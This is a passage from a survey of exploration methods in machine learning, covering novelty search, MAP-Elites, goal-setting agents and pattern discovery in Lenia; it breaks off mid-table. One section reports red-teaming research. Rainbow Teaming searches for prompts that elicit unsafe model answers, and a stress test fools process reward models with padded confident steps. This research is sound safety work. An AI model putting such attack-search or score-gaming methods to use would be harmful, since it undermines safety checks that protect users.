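A string of random words also has very high perplexity, so too large a bonus could reward nonsense, just as prediction error rewards watching coin flips. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) trains a model without checked answers by rewarding reasoning that leads consistently to the same result. It adds a curiosity reward for reasoning steps to which the model assigned low probability, and addresses part of the nonsense problem with a penalty that stops a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating that reward.

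Curiosity can also be useful without being a training reward. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent that operates phone apps looks up information when it is uncertain about an unfamiliar app.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

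$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of independent attempts has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training could therefore raise its success rate on a single attempt from 2% to 90% without enabling it to solve anything it could not have solved before. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that trained models beat the models they started from when each had one attempt, but that the original models solved more problems when both had many. Researchers at Nvidia, also in 2025, trained a model for longer on a wider range of tasks and found that it solved some problems the original never did, however many attempts the original had. The two results are compatible if short training mainly narrows a model's answers and longer, more varied training can extend what it can do.

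Exploration bonuses might help with the narrowing, because they reward a model for continuing to produce rare correct answers. They help less with problems the model cannot solve at all. A bonus can only reward an answer the model has produced. If a solution requires a long series of unlikely steps, the model may never produce it during training.

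## Searching for novelty instead of an objective

An exploration bonus usually supplements a task reward. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, drops the task reward and selects only for behaviour unlike anything found before. The program still checks whether an attempt has solved the task, but only so that it can stop when one has.

The method comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. If the candidates are neural networks that control a robot, one generation of novelty search goes as follows:

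1. Let each network control the robot for a fixed time, and record a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers describing what happened. In a maze, this could be the place where the robot stopped.
2. Score each network by the average distance from its descriptor to the nearest descriptors in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Add networks that score above a threshold to the archive.
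4. Copy the highest scorers, with random changes, to form the next generation.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, write the score as

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where *x* is the new descriptor, $\mu_i$ is its *i*-th nearest neighbour and *k* is the number of neighbours. Suppose that in the small maze with the dead end, three earlier attempts stopped at *a*, *b* and *c*, and a new one stops at *x*:

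```
. . . E . . .
. # # # # # .
. # . a b # x
. # . c . # .
. . . . . . .
```

In a straight line, *x* is 2 squares from *b*, 3 from *a* and about 3.16 from *c*. With *k* = 2, its novelty is (2 + 3)/2, or 2.5. Another attempt that stops at *a* has distances of 0, 1 and 1, so its novelty is 0.5. The distance score ranks this attempt above *x*, because *a* is 2 squares from the exit and *x* is 5, even though *a* is the dead end and *x* is on the way out.

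Lehman and Stanley used squared distances, which would make the two scores 6.5 and 0.5. The archive prevents an old behaviour from counting as new again once the population no longer produces it.

### The original experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot with sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the exit. They evolved the robot's neural network with NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They compared three ways of selecting networks and kept everything else the same. Each run allowed up to 250,000 attempts.

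| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of final position | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, and selection by closeness needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, selection by closeness worked no better than random selection. This is strong evidence of deception, since the same algorithm nearly always succeeded when it scored attempts by novelty instead.

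Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search does not have to try everything, because a huge number of networks produce the same behaviour, and walls and physics limit how many behaviours are possible. NEAT also tries simple networks first, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

They then tried a two-legged robot whose objective was to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Early networks simply fall over, and selection for distance favours those that fall furthest forward. Novelty search soon runs out of new ways to fall, after which a robot has to stay upright to do anything new. Over 50 runs, its best robots walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for selection by distance. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. The advantage is smaller than in the hard maze, but it shows the method can help outside mazes.

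Lehman and Stanley warn that their results do not prove novelty search is better in general. Novelty search does not select for improvements to a solution it has already found, so they suggest then fine-tuning the solution with an objective. They also report that in a replication by Jean-Baptiste Mouret, novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but combining novelty with the objective produced more exact solutions.

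### Harder mazes and surprise search

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) added two harder mazes and a related method, surprise search, which rewards a robot for ending up far from where the recent trend of the search would put it. The method predicts that position by grouping the robots' final positions into clusters and extending each cluster's movement between the last two generations in a straight line.

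If the centre of a cluster moved from (1, 1) to (2, 1), its predicted next position is (3, 1). A robot's score is its distance from that prediction, so a robot that stops at (3, 1) scores 0, even if no robot has been there before, and one that goes back to (1, 1) scores 2. Novelty search would reward the robot at (3, 1) more.

| | Hard | Very hard | Extremely hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route, in units | 360 | 442 | 552 |
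| Time steps per attempt | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Attempts per run | 75,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Runs solved by novelty search | 93 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
| Runs solved by surprise search | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
| Runs solved by closeness to the exit | few | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Novelty search became less reliable on harder mazes, even with more time and more than three times as many attempts. Escaping deception is therefore not enough to solve a long maze, because the search must also produce a network that can steer through every turn.

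All three mazes cover the same area, so the robot has about as many places to stop in each, and the decline doesn't show what happens when there are more behaviours to explore. The figures also don't give a rate of decline, because the layout, the time limit and the number of attempts all changed, and the researchers used a different number of neighbours in the hardest maze. Searching for the objective never led to a solution in the two hardest mazes, so the figures are no reason to return to it.

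However, people had designed these mazes to be deceptive. Gravina and colleagues also generated 60 mazes at random and ran each method 50 times per maze. Novelty search succeeded more often than selection by closeness in 40% of the mazes and less often in 15%, with no difference in the other 45%. Its advantage seems to depend heavily on how deceptive the problem is.

Surprise search beat novelty search in 40% of the generated mazes and lost in 8%. On the four designed mazes, Gravina and colleagues had tried about two dozen settings for surprise search and only six for novelty search, which may have helped surprise search there. They kept the settings fixed for the generated mazes, so tuning to each maze cannot explain surprise search's lead on those. It may have done better because it can return to a familiar area with a different network, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence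 for this.

### The choice of behaviour descriptor

Suppose two robots both finish two metres north of where they started. One walks evenly, with each foot on the ground 60% of the time. The other has found a new, limping gait, with one foot on the ground 20% of the time and the other 80%. If the descriptor is the final position, the distance between the robots is zero and the new gait earns nothing. If the descriptor is the share of time each foot touches the ground, the distance is

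$$\sqrt{(0.6-0.2)^2+(0.6-0.8)^2}\approx 0.45.$$

Researchers choose between these descriptors according to the kind of variety they want. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses foot contact to find varied ways of walking forward, and final position to find robots that can reach varied places. Researchers still use foot contact for simulated walkers, for example in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026).

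An unsuitable descriptor can leave out a whole kind of behaviour. *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (2022) searched for behaviours of a six-legged robot, using either its final position or its leg contact as the descriptor. Neither search found a way for the robot to roll onto its back. AURORA, a method that learns a descriptor by compressing recordings of the robot's whole movement, found such rolls. But for each task, AURORA found less variety than a search using a descriptor that people had designed for that task.

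Lehman and Stanley tested several descriptors in the hard maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times per attempt, which gives 400 numbers instead of two, made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into a four-by-four grid and treating all positions in a cell as the same made the search about three times slower, but it still worked.

Of the descriptors tested, only the objective itself seriously hurt novelty search, which solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs when each attempt was described only by its distance from the exit. The small maze shows why. The dead end at *a* and the second square in the top row are both two squares from the exit. A search that has already recorded *a* would give no credit for reaching that top-row square, although a robot there can go straight to the exit.

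These tests show that a descriptor can be very coarse or very detailed as long as it distinguishes useful intermediate steps from dead ends. But all the tests used enclosed mazes, and novelty search usually failed when the researchers opened the maze to the space outside.

Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, object that the results of novelty search depend on the beliefs of whoever chooses the descriptor, which makes it hard to judge the algorithm on its own. This criticism of the maze experiments is fair, because the task was to reach a place and the descriptor recorded the place reached, so the researchers had already chosen the aspect of behaviour that mattered. The comparison with objective-based search was still fair, because both methods used only the final position to calculate scores.

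Raisbeck and colleagues discuss a more general descriptor, which lists the actions an agent would take in a chosen set of situations. It requires less knowledge of the task, but someone still has to choose the situations. Two agents can also count as different because of a situation that neither ever encounters.

Tsompanas, Bull and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty Search Employed into the Development of Cancer Treatment Simulations*, optimised simulated particles that carry a drug to a tumour, aiming to minimise the number of surviving cancer cells. Adding a novelty score gave better results for the first four generations, but after ten generations an ordinary evolutionary algorithm was ahead. Novelty was measured by the particles' average final position, which may have had little to do with how well they killed cancer cells. The test was also small, with 20 candidates per generation and three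 starting populations.

### MAP-Elites and quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that differ from each other and are each good of their kind. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in full. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each feature into ranges. The combinations of ranges form a grid of cells, or niches. The algorithm then works as follows:

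1. Generate some random solutions and place each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a randomly altered copy of its occupant.
3. Measure the copy's performance and features to find its cell.
4. Put the copy there if the cell is empty or if it performs better than the present occupant. Otherwise discard it.
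5. Repeat from step 2.

Go-Explore's archive of places in Atari games works in much the same way.

Four imaginary robots show how MAP-Elites differs from novelty search and from multi-objective optimisation, which looks for the best trade-offs between several goals:

| Robot | Weight | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 kg | 1 m/s |
| B | 5 kg | 3 m/s |
| C | 10 kg | 2 m/s |
| D | 10 kg | 0.5 m/s |

If the goals are low weight and high speed, multi-objective optimisation keeps A and B. It discards C and D because B is lighter and faster than both. MAP-Elites, with weight as its feature, also keeps C, because C is the fastest robot in its weight range, and discards only D. Novelty search, with weight as its descriptor, favours neither C nor D because it doesn't use speed.

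C may be a step towards something better, even though it is of no use to someone who wants only the best robot. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) explains that researchers first developed quality-diversity methods to deal with deception. Designers now also use them to see a range of options.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". The features were a network's total connection cost and how far it was divided into separate modules. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling, or a version of novelty search in which similar solutions compete on performance. It also found the best-performing network, even though the ordinary algorithm optimised only for performance.

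When the researchers traced the ancestors of four good networks, the lines of descent often crossed distant parts of the grid. This supports the idea that solutions in one niche can be stepping stones to solutions in another, as with POET's transfers between obstacle courses. But Mouret and Clune called their results preliminary and planned to redo the experiments. The basic algorithm also relies on random changes, which can make it slow when solutions have many adjustable parts, according to *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

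### Finding varied failures in language models

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when developers use a single harmfulness score to search for prompts that make a language model fail, they can keep finding versions of one successful attack. Training the model on those examples might not fix its other weaknesses.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses MAP-Elites to avoid this. Its main archive is a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten categories of harm and ten styles of prompt. One language model rewrites a prompt from the archive to fit another cell, and the model under test answers it. A third model compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt that produced the more harmful answer is stored there. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts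 in the archives for two Llama models produced unsafe answers, and 98% did so for two other models.

Researchers can use the same method to look for ordinary mistakes. In a test with trivia questions, the grid sorted questions by topic, question word and length. Rainbow Teaming, which reuses earlier questions, filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch.

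A full grid can still contain little variety. Rainbow Teaming normally rejects a new prompt that is too similar to the one it came from. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of overlap in the prompts' wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was reusing effective prompts in many cells with small changes. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell of the archive instead of one.

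To test retraining, Samvelyan and colleagues collected 1,500 prompts that they had found for Llama 2-chat 7B. They trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them and kept the other 300 for testing:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 prompts kept for testing | 92% | 0.3% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| PAIR, a different search method | 14% | 0% |

The model's scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. The retraining looks almost perfect in the first row, but those prompts came from searches against the old model. A new search could adapt to the retrained model, and 39% of the prompts in its archive still worked. The PAIR result suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to Rainbow Teaming's own prompts, although PAIR had not been very successful before the retraining. Samvelyan and colleagues expected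 more rounds of searching and retraining to help further, but didn't test this.

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) looked for failures in models that score each step of another model's reasoning. Developers use these scores to choose between answers or as a training reward. The search turned correct solutions into wrong ones and recorded a failure if the score went up. It used a grid of five kinds of change and five sizes.

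One weakness came from averaging the step scores. If four steps average 0.6 and a change adds four empty but confident steps that score 0.9, the average rises to 0.75. Using the lowest step score instead prevents this, because extra steps can't raise the minimum. For one widely used scoring model, the search found 44 failures of this kind with averaging and one with the minimum.

Retraining on the failures lowered the failure rate from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the version. Shihab and Afrin attribute the drop to the retraining, not to the variety of the archive. A varied archive can help developers understand what goes wrong, but this experiment gives no evidence that it is better training data.

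They also warn against treating coverage as a measure of safety. In a simulation with 576 cells, they assigned a severity to the failure in each cell, then repaired every cell the search had reached. Increasing coverage from 55% to 82% didn't make the worst remaining failure any less severe, and at 96% it was still 62% as severe as the worst one at the start. A coverage figure can put an upper limit on the average damage, but a guarantee about the worst case would also require knowing how far any possible failure lies from one already tested, which a grid of 25 cells can't show for every way of writing a wrong solution.

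## Agents that set their own goals

Novelty search rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new, but the robot never tries to reach any particular place. An agent can instead pick an outcome in advance, such as a ball in the far corner, and try to produce it. Colas, Karch and colleagues call an agent that does this "autotelic", from the Greek words for "self" and "end". Their survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), defines a goal as a pair:

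$$g = (z_g, R_g).$$

Here $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates (9, 6), and $R_g$ is a function that measures how close an attempt came to the goal. In ordinary goal-conditioned learning, the agent also receives a goal as an input, but engineers choose the goals and write the reward for each. An autotelic agent picks its own goals from a goal space, the set of goals it can express. Colas and colleagues also distinguish autotelic agents from those that earn bonuses for surprise or novelty. Such bonuses reward an agent for what it learns about the world, while self-set goals reward it for what it can control.

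The best-known method of this kind is the intrinsically motivated goal exploration process, or IMGEP. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, set out what it is supposed to achieve as a loss:

$$L(\Pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(g,c)\sim T}\big[R_g\big],$$

where $\Pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing a movement, *c* is the starting situation and *T* is a set of test goals and situations. The agent cannot compute this loss, because it never learns which goals are in *T*. It therefore tries to produce as wide a range of outcomes as possible, in the hope that some will be close to whatever the test asks for.

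### One attempt serves many goals

The simplest version begins with a few random movements, stores their outcomes in a memory, and then repeats five steps:

1. Sample a goal from the goal space.
2. Find the past attempt whose outcome came closest to that goal.
3. Copy its movement with small random changes.
4. Run the new movement and observe the outcome.
5. Store the movement and its outcome, so that the agent can reuse them for any later goal.

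Suppose a robot arm pushes a ball around a walled 10-by-10 square. The ball starts each attempt in the centre, at (5, 5). The agent doesn't know where the walls are, and the first goal it samples is (14, 12), which lies outside them.

| Past attempt | Where the ball stopped | Distance to (14, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 5) | 10.6 |
| B | (5, 8) | 9.8 |
| C | (8, 7) | 7.8 |

The agent copies C with small changes. If the ball stops at (9, 7), it is still 7.1 from the goal, and no movement could get it there. But the ball has gone further right than before. If the agent later samples the goal (9, 6), it can start from this attempt, which missed that position by only 1.

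Even a change for the worse can be useful. Suppose the ball had stopped at (8, 4) instead, 10 from the goal and farther away than C. If the agent later samples (8, 3) as a goal, that failed attempt is only 1 away, while the closest of the first three attempts is 2.8 away. In Forestier and colleagues' version, a wheeled robot tries to move a ball by (100, 100) inside a square of this size and learns from the attempt in the same way.

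*Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (Péré, Sigaud and colleagues, 2018) explains why random goals work well even when many are impossible. When a goal lies beyond everything the agent has achieved, the closest past outcome is usually at the edge of what it has achieved, and varying the attempt that produced that outcome tends to push the edge outwards. The agent therefore explores new territory without calculating novelty. But if the goals came from a 30 by 30 square around the arena, eight out of nine would lie outside the walls, and the agent would spend most of its time on movements that leave the ball near the walls.

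IMGEPs are therefore closely related to novelty search. MAP-Elites also fits the definition if each cell of its grid is treated as the goal of performing as well as possible while landing in that cell. A target adds a way to measure improvement, since the agent can compare its latest miss with earlier ones.

### Choosing what to practise

An agent that picks goals at random wastes attempts on goals it has mastered and goals it can never reach. Learning progress, meaning improvement in reaching goals, is low for both. In work from 2013, Adrien Baranes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer had a robot track its progress in each region of a goal space and choose more goals from the regions where progress was fastest.

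Forestier, Portelas and colleagues apply the idea to groups of goals in a 2022 expanded version of the 2017 paper. Each object in the scene has its own goal space of places or paths for that object. The agent chooses an object according to its recent progress with that object, then picks one of the object's goals at random. In one attempt out of five, it makes no random changes to the movement and uses the result to update its estimate of progress. If it misses a goal by 1 after missing the most similar earlier goal by 3, its progress is 2.

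In their simulations, the agent chooses an object at random 20% of the time and otherwise in proportion to its average progress on each. Suppose its average progress is 0.06 for a stick, 0.02 for its own hand and 0 for a cat that wanders on its own. It will practise with the stick about 67% of the time, with its hand 27% and with the cat 7%. Once it has mastered the stick, progress there falls and it turns to other objects. The random choices let it notice if a previously unlearnable object has become learnable.

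### Experiments with tools

Forestier and colleagues tested this in three environments where an agent has to learn to use one object before it can move another. In a two-dimensional simulation, an arm can grab a magnetic stick and use it to pull a toy otherwise out of reach. In a scene built in the video game Minecraft, the agent has to avoid water, fetch a pickaxe and break blocks to reach a cart. In the third, a real robot arm can push two joysticks, one of which controls a second robot that can hit a ball. All three also contain objects the agent cannot affect.

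The table gives the median share of possible positions that the agents reached for each object, except in the cart column, which counts distinct outcomes. For the blocks, 3% means the agent broke none.

| How the agent chose goals | Stick | Toy | Blocks | Cart | Right joystick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goals, only random movements | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0 | 0.9% |
| Always the toy, cart or ball | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0 | 0.3% |
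| All objects together in one goal | 11% | 0% | 11% | 0 | 0% |
| An object picked at random | 36% | 0% | 77% | 162 | 11% |
| An object picked by learning progress | 61% | 3% | 84% | 360 | 18% |
| Objects in an order set by people | 67% | 3% | 100% | 787 | 17% |

Agents that practised only with the final object did no better than agents moving at random. In Minecraft, where the final object was a cart, random behaviour never moved it in 800,000 attempts. Agents practising where to walk came across the pickaxe in about 10% of attempts. Practising with the pickaxe broke blocks about 1% of the time, and practising with blocks led agents to the cart about 8% of the time. Practice with each object led to the next, but an agent pursuing only the cart had no reason to pick up the pickaxe.

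Dividing the goals by object helped more than choosing well among the objects. An agent with a single goal space has to aim for a position for every object at once, and many of those combinations are impossible. Choosing objects by learning progress brought a smaller improvement over choosing at random. That improvement seems to come mainly from ignoring objects the agent can't control, since random choice did about as well when the researchers removed those objects from the simulation.

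The results also varied widely between runs. In a quarter of the simulated runs, agents guided by learning progress never moved the toy, while in some others they moved it to more than half of the possible positions. The 2017 version of the paper had only three robot runs for each way of choosing goals and found no clear difference between learning progress and random choice. The later version did find a difference, and its result is more convincing because it had 23 runs with learning progress and 16 with random choice on the real robot.

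Forestier and colleagues also tested whether the trained Minecraft agents could move the cart to chosen positions, which is a different skill from reaching many positions while exploring. Agents guided by learning progress reached a median of 11% of the new targets, compared with 9% for those that chose at random, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents that had followed a human-designed order reached 17%, and they had also explored most widely in Minecraft. Self-chosen goals therefore worked less well there than knowing which tool comes first, and they are more useful when nobody knows the right order.

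The method needs little computing power because it chooses a movement just by searching its memory. The real robot's 20,000 attempts ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. But because the stored movements are fixed, the method works poorly in unfamiliar starting situations. Newer autotelic agents often train one neural network that takes the goal as an input and can generalise from one goal to another. Forestier and colleagues note that such networks typically need millions of training steps.

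### Exploring after reaching a goal

The random changes in the third step of the loop can cause derailment, the problem Go-Explore avoids by returning to a stored place before it explores. Suppose the first half of a movement grabs the stick and the second half swings it. If the agent varies both halves, the arm will usually miss the stick, and the agent will learn nothing about what the stick can do.

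Forestier and colleagues therefore had the agent keep its movement unchanged until the target object first moved, and vary only what came afterwards. By the end of training, agents practising with the stick moved it in 95% of attempts, compared with 7% when they varied the whole movement. For the toy, the figures were 53% and 0.9%. The agents also moved the stick to a median of 62% of its possible positions, compared with 13%. This change had a larger effect than choosing objects by learning progress.

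Zhao Yang and colleagues (2022) call this approach post-exploration. They compared otherwise identical goal-setting agents with and without it, and the agents with it reached more varied states in grid mazes and simulated control tasks. The Go-Explore comparisons had not isolated this effect because they changed several things at once.

### Aiming at a distant target

Practising everything is wasteful if the designers care about only one difficult task, but practising only that task failed in all three tool environments. DISCOVER, which Leander Diaz-Bone and colleagues introduced in 2025, selects intermediate goals that lead towards the target. It uses two estimates that the agent learns anyway, of how well it can get from the start to a candidate goal and from there to the target. It also favours goals for which these estimates are uncertain.

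In the tool simulation, such an agent would ideally practise with the stick because it leads to the toy, and ignore objects that do not. Diaz-Bone and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the time until the target comes within reach depends on the target's initial distance, not on the size of the whole goal space. In their experiments, DISCOVER solved tasks that earlier exploration methods could not.

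The second estimate is the weak point, because the agent has to judge the route to a target it has never reached. If it judged by straight-line distance in the small maze, it would choose the dead end under the exit. The preference for uncertain goals should eventually lead it to try other routes, but this may take a long time.

### Learning the goal space from images

In the tool experiments, people had decided what counted as an object and how to describe its position. Péré and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn a goal space from images. Their simulated seven-joint arm could move a ball or an arrow, and they trained the agent in two stages.

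In the first stage, the agent watches images of the object in many positions and learns to compress each image into a few numbers. It can do this with an autoencoder, a neural network that passes an image through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. If the middle layer holds only ten numbers, for example, the network has to use them for whatever varies between images, here mainly the object's position. In the second stage, the agent samples a list of such numbers as a goal and tries to produce an image that compresses to nearly the same list.

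With four of the five compression methods, agents explored about as well as, or better than, agents given a hand-made goal space based on the object's true position. In one pair of runs, an agent with a learned space moved the ball about 2,400 times, compared with about 1,600 for an agent with the hand-made one. Agents using the fifth method rarely moved the ball.

Surprisingly, ten numbers often worked better than the two needed to describe the ball's position. Péré and colleagues attribute this to goals the arm cannot achieve, which push the agent outwards. Using more numbers increases the share of such goals, because a circle fills 79% of the square around it, but its ten-dimensional equivalent fills only 0.25% of the surrounding cube. The outcomes also became more concentrated near the edge of the arm's reach.

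The researchers had generated the first-stage images by placing the object at random throughout an area slightly larger than the arm could reach. This limited the agents' independence, because they didn't have to discover what kinds of outcome were possible, only how to produce them.

### Separating one object from another

Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018), in *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, made the scene harder by adding a second ball that moved at random and that the arm couldn't touch. They compared entangled compression, in which a single number can depend on both balls, with disentangled compression, in which each number describes one property of one ball.

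Suppose an entangled number is the sum of the two balls' horizontal positions. The sum is 2, and the agent's goal is to make it 5. The arm misses its ball, but the other ball happens to drift 3 units to the right. The agent then stores the arm's movement as a perfect solution, even though the movement did not cause the change.

The researchers divided each learned space into small groups of numbers, and the agents chose among the groups based on learning progress, as with the objects in the tool experiments. Agents using the disentangled space explored as well as agents given the true positions of both balls. Learning progress was high only for the numbers that described the movable ball, so the agents also learned which part of the scene they could control.

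With the entangled space, dividing the numbers into groups made exploration worse than leaving them together. Each group held only part of the ball's position, and measured progress went up and down at random. Learning progress can steer an agent away from distractions only if its goal space already represents them separately from what the agent can control. The experiment also relied on images in which the two balls' positions were independent, which makes them easier to separate than objects that usually move together.

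### Searching for patterns in Lenia

Goal exploration can also help scientists discover what a complex system can do. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer, 2019) applied it to Lenia, a cellular automaton that Bert Chan designed. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update according to their neighbours' states. In Conway's Game of Life, the most famous example, each cell is either on or off, while a cell in Lenia can have any value between 0 and 1. Some starting grids in Lenia develop into compact moving shapes that look like microscopic animals.

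In each attempt, the search chooses a starting grid of 256 × 256 cells and seven numbers that control the update rule, then runs Lenia for 200 steps. Completely random grids look like static and mostly produce patterns that spread everywhere, so the researchers used small neural networks to generate smoother starting grids. The search varied those networks instead of individual cells.

They compared random search with four goal spaces, using ten runs of 5,000 attempts for each:

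| Goal space | Variety of animals | Variety of other patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Five hand-made features, such as total activity | Lower | High |
| Learned beforehand from 558 patterns, half of them known animals | High | High |
| Learned during the search | High | High |
| Random features | Low | Low |

Random search tried the widest range of settings but found less varied patterns than the searches that used hand-made or learned goal spaces. Many different settings evidently lead to similar results, and choosing goals among the results avoids some of that repetition. The goal space learned during the search did as well as the one trained on known animals, so the agent didn't need examples from an expert.

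Random features gave no overall advantage over random search, although they had worked well for curiosity bonuses in video games. A curiosity bonus only has to detect change, whereas a goal space also has to place similar patterns close together. Otherwise, varying the past attempt nearest to the goal is no better than varying an arbitrary one.

The comparison between learned and hand-made goal spaces is less certain, because it depends on how variety is measured. Reinke and colleagues counted how many cells of a separate 13-dimensional grid the patterns filled. Some of the grid's dimensions were the hand-made features, but the others came from an autoencoder of the same general type as those used for the learned goal spaces, which might have favoured the learned spaces. The grid had about 97 billion cells, so a run of 5,000 attempts could have filled at most a tiny fraction of them.

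The researchers also found that learned spaces are biased. Autoencoders tend to capture the overall shape of a pattern and blur its fine detail. Animals differ mostly in shape, while the patterns that fill the whole grid differ mostly in detail. A learned space is therefore good at telling animals apart, although no one designed it to look for them.

### A hierarchy of goal spaces

If an agent searches a single compressed space that favours one kind of difference, it can search thoroughly and still miss patterns that differ in other ways. *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (2020) addresses this problem with a method called HOLMES. The paper proposes a new aim, "meta-diversity", which means finding several ways to describe patterns and a variety of patterns under each description.

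HOLMES starts with a single autoencoder. When its reconstructions stop improving, the method sorts the patterns found so far into two groups and gives each group a new autoencoder, which can specialise in the features that matter for that group. Each group can later split again. For example, one branch might come to describe the outlines of animals, and another the texture of patterns that cover the grid. The agent first chooses a branch, then a goal within it.

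Without guidance, HOLMES found many types of compact pattern in fewer than 15,000 training steps. Some emit other patterns, and Chan's original paper on Lenia had left open whether such patterns existed. This is stronger evidence than a higher variety score because the question came from outside the experiment. However, the hierarchy depends on what autoencoders can represent and on a splitting rule that people chose.

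People can also use the branches to guide the search. They look at examples from each branch and say which branches they find interesting, and the agent then samples more goals from those. They don't have to describe what they want in a formula. HOLMES needed very little feedback to move towards the preferred patterns. But the user in this test was a program with consistent preferences, and real scientists may change their minds once they see something unexpected.

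### From single patterns to whole systems

In more recent work, people help choose the measurements and examine the results. In 2025, Thomas Michel and colleagues applied goal exploration to Flow-Lenia, a version of Lenia in which the total amount of activity stays constant and different patterns can follow different rules. Their goals describe properties of a whole simulated world, such as its complexity or how much evolution seems to occur in it. The search found more varied worlds than random search did, and researchers can browse them with an interactive tool. People still have to judge whether a world that scores high for evolution shows anything they would call evolution.

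Jonathan Grizou and colleagues (2020) also used the method in physical experiments, where it chose recipes for oil droplets that move in water and discovered a variety of behaviours. Physical experiments are slow, so reusing each result for many goals is especially valuable. For the same reason, Reinke and colleagues limited their Lenia searches to 5,000 attempts.

In most of these studies the agent works open-loop, meaning it sets the starting conditions and then only watches. Closed-loop control, in which behaviour responds to what happens along the way, is harder to find. Gautier Hamon and colleagues (2025) searched for it in the Lenia patterns themselves. They set goals for where a pattern should end up, placed obstacles in its way, and used gradient descent to adjust the starting conditions and rules. They found patterns that change course but keep their shape when they hit an obstacle,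 and many also survived disturbances that had not occurred during the search.

The feedback in that case is inside the pattern, and the agent still does nothing once the simulation has started. To steer a developing pattern or a chemical reaction, the agent would have to store policies that react to observations instead of storing fixed starting conditions. Forestier and colleagues' Minecraft agents already stored such policies on a small scale. Each item in their memory was a neural network with 1,411 parameters that chose the next action from the objects' current positions, and the agents varied these networks the way the robot arm varied its movements.

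## The argument that a changed loss is still a fixed objective

Agents that set their own goals still depend on people to decide how to measure an outcome and how to pick the next goal. A critic can find something similar in every method so far: part of the objective changes, but something behind it stays the same. The argument has no standard statement, but its pieces fit together like this:

1. A static objective limits what a learner can come to do.
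2. Setting an opponent against the loss changes its value during training, but not the rules of the game.
3. Giving the learner many objectives changes its current target, but not the measure of novelty or the goal space.
4. Both methods therefore move the fixed element up a level without removing it.

Cisneros argues for a version of the first premise, as do Jiang and colleagues. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) comes close to the third premise with its remark that "tasks are just a different setting of the same carefully designed objective". Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn come closest to the whole argument in *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (2018), although they are more hopeful about adversarial training than the argument suggests.

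### Four things that can stay fixed

"Fixed objective" can refer to four things. The target is the outcome the learner is trying to produce now, such as a ball at (9, 6). The loss is the function that scores its attempt. The rule that generates losses determines the next loss from what has happened so far. The space is the set of inputs, opponents, tasks or goals that rule can draw from.

| Method | Target | Loss | Rule that generates losses | Space |
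|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against altered images | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed set of perturbations |
| GAN generator | Fixed | Changes with the discriminator | Fixed | Fixed training images |
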